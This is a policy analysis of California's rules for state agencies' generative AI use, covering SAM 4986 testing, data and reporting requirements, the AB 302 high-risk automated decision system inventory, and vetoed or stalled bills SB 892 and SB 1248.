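Executive branch agencies must follow extra rules when they try out GenAI. SAM 4986.6 distinguishes a proof of concept, which tests whether a technology works, from a minimum viable product, a basic version the agency uses to learn what users need before it builds more.

An agency must run a proof of concept in a CDT-approved sandbox, using only public data. It hosts a minimum viable product in an approved production environment but tests it in a separate test environment. In both cases, it must scan any state data for sensitive material, such as health records or federal tax information, and block what it finds. The agency must then check that the tool is accurate and relevant, and address problems such as bias and false output. SAM sets no minimum accuracy, so the agency decides how accurate the tool must be.

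These limits protect residents' data but make the tests less realistic. A department building a benefits chatbot could test it on general questions but not on real applicants' cases. It would need to invent applicants, or wait until launch to see how the chatbot handles unusual incomes and households.

The hosting rules in 4986.5 direct agencies to buy cloud infrastructure through CDT and to get online software through either CDT or the Department of General Services' Software Licensing Program. All applications must run in a CDT-approved data center. In its July 2025 guidance, however, CDT let departments contract directly with a vendor or reseller if they could not get a tool through its cloud contracts or marketplace. Agencies that buy this way must use the state's cloud and AI contract terms and submit the risk form.

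A GenAI tool that is part of an IT project must go through the Project Delivery Lifecycle (SIMM 19H) instead of the Project Approval Lifecycle, which the state still uses for other IT projects. The California Department of Technology (CDT) describes the newer process as better able to adapt as needs change. The agency must complete the risk and privacy assessments before it starts to buy or build, and CDT can place the project under its oversight framework.

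### Training and everyday use

SAM 4986.13 requires executive branch agencies to ensure staff complete the training they need for their duties. But agencies only have to "consider" requiring basic training for all employees before they introduce a tool, or advanced training for technology and security staff. Each department's designated purchasing contacts, however, must complete a GenAI course.

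Under SAM 4986.12, a person must verify any GenAI output that an executive branch agency uses to make decisions. The risk form seems to conflict with this rule, because it rates the use of unverified output in decisions as moderate risk, while SAM prohibits it. The two may be compatible because the form has a stricter test for verification. A check by someone who is not a qualified expert, or who does not compare the output with the original source, would satisfy SAM's general wording but not the form's test.

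Staff must also use state-approved accounts and equipment, opt out of letting vendors train models on their data where they can, and not present GenAI content as their own work. They also may not use GenAI to create information that "lacks broad factual verification or consensus", a ban so broad that, taken literally, it could rule out a summary of an unsettled scientific debate.

The most important change to these rules concerns confidential data. The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2025) barred users from entering confidential, proprietary or sensitive state data into "commercially available GenAI". Since almost every major tool is commercially available, this seemed to ban confidential data even from a product that the agency had bought, assessed and secured. Such a ban would also be inconsistent with the risk form, which rates uses involving confidential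 data as high risk but does not prohibit them.

The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) has a narrower ban. Users may not enter confidential, sensitive or personal information into GenAI systems that their organization has not "issued, authorized, or approved". An employee can now put a confidential contract into a commercial assistant that the department has approved, but not into a personal account with the same product. The department's *February 2026 Revision Summary* (2026) calls this a minor clarification, but it was a substantial change for anyone who had followed the old wording literally.

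The new wording leaves a gap when a department approves a tool only for low-risk work. An employee who enters medical records into that tool does not clearly break the revised rule, because the department has approved the tool. SIMM 150 addresses this by telling agencies to limit such tools to staff who do not use confidential or personal data with them. Departments would be wise to state in their policies which data each approved tool may receive.

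### How the corrections department applied the rules

The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* repeats many of SAM's requirements, including sandbox testing and human checks of output, but gives more power to the department's chief information officer, who must approve every use of GenAI before staff begin. The officer cannot delegate that decision, even for GenAI that is an incidental part of another product.

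The department is also stricter about training, which staff must complete before they use GenAI that may involve the department's data. Anyone who contests a decision made using GenAI must have access to human review. The chief information officer or a designee must audit compliance at least every two years, and employees who break the policy may face discipline.

The department revised the part of the policy on roles and responsibilities on March 27, 2026, a month after the change to SAM, but the policy still bans staff from entering confidential and sensitive data into "commercially available" GenAI. Corrections staff therefore appear to remain under the older, stricter rule, even for commercial tools that their chief information officer has approved. A manager who needs an exception can request a security variance.

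## What must agencies report, and what have the reports shown?

State agencies must give information about their GenAI tools to CDT, security agencies and the public, but the public cannot see how a state agency rated a tool's risk. The state does publish a list of high-risk systems, but under a separate law that defines them differently. CDT's first report under that law, in January 2025, listed no systems, and its second, in June 2026, listed six in use.

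### The inventory for CDT

Under section 4986.3 of California's State Administrative Manual, senior managers in each department under the Governor must keep an inventory of the GenAI uses they have rated high risk and send it to CDT on request. The section has no reporting schedule. CDT should already know about most high-risk purchases because agencies submit the form before they award a contract. An inventory could also show which tools they went on to use.

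The duty was broader in March 2024, when the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Inventory, Procurement, and Risk Assessment* (2024) applied it to all state entities and every level of risk. SAM 4986.11 retains part of that duty by requiring State Entities to list all their GenAI systems in their security plans.

CDT does not appear to have published how many risk assessments it has received, how many consultations it has held or how many GenAI uses agencies have rated high risk.

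### Incident reports

SAM 4986.11 also requires every State Entity to promptly report suspected or confirmed GenAI incidents to oversight agencies, along with any new threats and methods of attack it identifies. The procedure is in SIMM 5340-A, *Information Security Incident Response and Reporting*, which the California Department of Technology rewrote in February 2026.

An agency must report an incident immediately through an online system called Cal-CSIRS, which sends the report to CDT's Office of Information Security, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the Highway Patrol's computer crimes unit. Emailing any of them is not a substitute. The agency normally has to send updates every 48 hours, and it must record any financial loss and corrective action before closing the case. If the incident involves personal information, the agency may also have to notify the people affected.

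CDT's examples of reportable incidents include entering confidential data into publicly accessible AI tools, which it describes as "platforms not solely owned and operated by the organization". That description fits almost every commercial product, including an assistant that a department has approved for confidential work. CDT probably didn't mean to include approved tools, because the example covers only entries that could lead to unauthorized disclosure, and CDT narrowed SAM's ban on putting confidential data into commercial tools that same month. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 26-01* (2026) announced the new edition but did not mention AI.

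The reporting rules cover data leaks better than wrong answers. If a chatbot gets a fact wrong but no data leaks and the system keeps running, the agency probably has nothing to report. However, CDT also counts violations of an acceptable use policy as incidents, so if an employee denied a claim because of unverified GenAI output, the department would arguably have to report it.

It is also unclear whether bodies outside the Governor's authority must follow this procedure. SAM 4986.11 applies to all State Entities, but in SIMM 5340-A, CDT cites a statute that lets those bodies adopt the procedure voluntarily and drop it at any time. The State Controller's Office, for example, could argue that it must report a leak but may choose how.

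Under *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.law), the Office of Emergency Services analyzes how GenAI could endanger critical infrastructure and sends the Legislature a separate high-level summary each year.

### What the public can see

SAM 4986.10 requires agencies to label all content that GenAI has created or substantially altered. When the content concerns a government service, the agency must put a disclaimer before it and explain how to contact an employee. Agencies must also let people opt out of GenAI and speak to a person. There is no exception for text that an employee has checked, so a caseworker who sends a letter that GenAI largely wrote should include the disclaimer even after correcting every line.

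An agency that trains a model on data from customers or other outside sources must tell the people concerned what data it collects, processes or shares with partners.

Under SAM 4986.4, agencies must also publish a summary of the training data for GenAI systems they develop and offer to Californians, even if the service is free. The first summaries were due by January 1, 2026, for systems that agencies had developed or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Agencies must update the summaries every year. A department that buys a finished chatbot does not have to publish a summary under this section. It is less clear what a department must publish if it builds a public chatbot on a company's model, since it may know little about the data the company used.

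Residents cannot see completed risk assessments. The California Department of Technology (CDT) marks them as confidential and cites two sections of the Government Code that may exempt them from public records requests. It has also kept the high-risk GenAI inventory secret, refusing a request for a copy from the news outlet CalMatters (2025). CDT's chief information security officer, Vitaliy Panych, called releasing the inventory an unnecessary security risk.

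This secrecy has some justification, since a completed form describes a tool's safeguards and could help an attacker. But CDT could publish the name, purpose and rating of most tools without describing their safeguards. It already publishes more than that about the automated decision systems in its other inventory, including the personal data they use and an outline of their security controls. Without at least the ratings, outsiders can't check whether two departments rated the same product differently, or whether a tool deserved its low rating.

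### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The public inventory comes from AB 302, a 2023 law that requires CDT to survey state agencies about their high-risk automated decision systems and report to the Legislature every year. The law defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. The system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as on access to housing, education or health care. The law excludes ordinary tools such as spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases.

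| | GenAI inventory | Automated decision system inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Executive Order N-12-23 and SAM 4986.3 | AB 302 |
| Technology | GenAI only | Generative or not |
| Test for "high-risk" | A high rating on SIMM 5305-F | Helps make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Who reports | Departments under the Governor | State offices and departments, California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings and professional licensing boards |
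| Who receives it | CDT, on request | The Legislature, every year |
| Published? | No | Yes |

The California Static Risk Assessment, which the corrections department uses to predict whether people leaving prison will be arrested again, meets only the AB 302 test. It calculates a score from age, gender and criminal history and generates no content, so the GenAI rules do not cover it.

In the reverse case, a department might use GenAI to write thank-you letters to volunteers and give the tool their names and home addresses. The department would rate this use high risk on the form because it involves personal information. But the tool makes no recommendation and affects nobody's rights, so it would not belong in the AB 302 inventory.

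A system can also meet both tests. The California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of GenAI that ranks job applications, where an employee then uses the ranking to reject applicants. CDT tells agencies to answer the AB 302 survey even if they have already submitted a 5305-F for the same system, because the definitions differ.

A tool at the Department of Cannabis Control shows how the two ratings could differ. The tool, which is still in development, uses OpenAI's technology to check whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children. The department reported it as high-risk under AB 302, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The cannabis department also completed a GenAI risk assessment, which CDT reviewed, but the rating is not public. Because pictures of packaging need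 not contain personal information, that rating might well be only moderate.

### From no systems to six

For its first report, the California Department of Technology (CDT) surveyed 204 state agencies and received 198 responses. None of the responses listed a high-risk system, according to CDT's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

This was hard to believe, because the corrections department was known to use COMPAS, a program that scores people in prison, and the Employment Development Department had used Thomson Reuters software to detect unemployment fraud. Around the end of 2020, the employment department paused benefits for 1.1 million people after the software gave applicants fraud scores, CalMatters reported, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. (The outlet's 2026 story gives 600,000 as the number of people whose benefits the department paused.)

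Legislative staff had also estimated that a bill requiring risk assessments of similar systems would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that he could not fully explain the discrepancy and suggested that agencies might be considering future systems. He also said it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that CDT knew only what they reported. In its guidance, CDT told agencies that needed help with the law to ask their own lawyers.

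In June 2026 the California Department of Technology listed six systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation | Assesses needs, such as drug treatment, and recommends programs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release |
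| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates whether GenAI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Rates unemployment claims for fraud risk |

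CDT also listed the cannabis tool and a discontinued trial in which one state university campus used a customized GPT model to check whether job applicants met minimum qualifications.

According to the report, people with the highest score on the static risk assessment cannot enter the state's community reentry programs and face closer supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one must go to the county that reported their criminal history. California State University acknowledged that outside studies had found false positives in AI writing detection, especially for non-native English speakers.

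The 2026 report also weakens the argument that disclosing the use of fraud software would help criminals. The employment department gave that reason in 2025 when it refused to say whether it still used the software, but a year later it described the Thomson Reuters tool to CDT for a public report.

At least some of the systems were in use well before the first survey. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). CDT said the list was longer because it had evaluated the responses more thoroughly, met with agencies and questioned them about their systems.

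That explanation is incomplete. CDT interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems, which could rule out systems that didn't belong on the list but couldn't uncover ones that an agency had left out. The interviews therefore don't explain why the corrections department said no in 2024 and yes in 2025. CDT also sent detailed instructions and let agencies add systems after the deadline, and the press coverage may have made agencies more careful.

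After reviewing the definition, six agencies withdrew seven systems, and CDT agreed with them. Most of these decisions look reasonable. Caltrans, the transportation department, withdrew two research tools that do not make decisions about individuals, and the California Science Center withdrew a camera system whose automated features it had turned off. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system for "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" on the grounds that the law excludes systems that only compile data, but the description is too brief for an outsider to check whether that is all the system does.

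### What the inventory may still miss

In the CalMatters commentary *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law argued that the law depends entirely on agencies reporting their own systems, with no way to verify their answers and no penalty for failing to report. When they asked CDT for the data behind the 2025 report, they wrote, they received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency.

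Copeland and Glaberson also named two systems they believe should be on the 2026 list. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other predicts health risks and underuse of services among people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for low-income people. Both seem close to the law's health care category, and CDT did not explain their absence. An agency might argue that a fixed scoring formula is a "calculator", which the law excludes, or that a prediction does not directly affect anyone's care.

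CDT's description of the law could also lead agencies to leave systems out. In the 2026 report, CDT noted that the six areas named in the law leave out others, such as tax. But the law introduces those areas with the word "including", so they appear to be examples. CDT itself accepted systems that affect unemployment benefits and business licenses, which are not among the six.

Some of the omissions that CalMatters identified are easier to defend. The report leaves out GenAI pilots that help businesses file taxes and support state employees who work on homelessness. It also leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant that state employees can use to draft documents and research policy. Poppy may not meet the AB 302 definition, because a drafting assistant does not usually produce a score or recommendation about a person. It could still be high risk under the GenAI form if employees enter personal data,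 but the public would not know because that inventory is secret.

The record from 2025 and 2026 is direct evidence about the AB 302 inventory but only indirect evidence about the GenAI form, and it does not show that agencies rate GenAI tools too low. The form has more detailed criteria than the survey, and CDT sees many completed forms. But the form and the survey both depend on agencies' own judgment, and the 2025 result shows that agencies can overlook even well-known systems when CDT accepts their answers without checking.

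### Older systems and the failed bills

Judging by CDT's descriptions, none of the six systems in use appears to be GenAI, so the GenAI form would not have applied to them, even though they affect parole, education and unemployment benefits. State rules on security, privacy and contracts still apply to older systems, and the corrections department has commissioned outside studies of its tools.

The gap is still large because automated decision tools had become ubiquitous over the previous thirty years, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 892* (2024). The bill, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have narrowed the gap by requiring CDT to write a purchasing standard for automated decision systems. All state contracts for these systems would have had to meet the standard from January 1, 2027.

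Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 20, 2024. In his *SB 892 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that it would have disrupted technology projects already under way, caused delays and added unbudgeted costs. He also cited AB 302 and the 2023 executive order as evidence that the state was already addressing the risks. Neither was a close substitute for the bill, because the AB 302 inventory listed no systems four months later and CDT's detailed rules under the executive order cover only GenAI.

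SB 1248, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, would instead have regulated how agencies use these systems when they provide services. Among other restrictions, it would have barred agencies from making an adverse decision about someone based solely on a system's output, according to a California Legislature analysis. Elevate California supported the bill, while several labor groups, including the public employees' union AFSCME, opposed it. The bill passed one Senate committee 13 to 0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026). CalMatters reported that this killed the bill.

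The ban might have had little effect on the fraud software, because the employment department says a person reviews all of the software's output. It could have affected the static risk assessment more, because the highest score alone seems to keep someone out of a reentry program. That would have depended on whether such programs counted as "services" under the bill.

The AB 302 inventory is temporary, and CDT expects to report annually until 2029. An earlier version of another Cabaldon bill would have extended the requirement to 2032, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719* (2026). The version that became law in June 2026 was about access to connected vehicles, as CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026) shows, and the extension appears to have been dropped.
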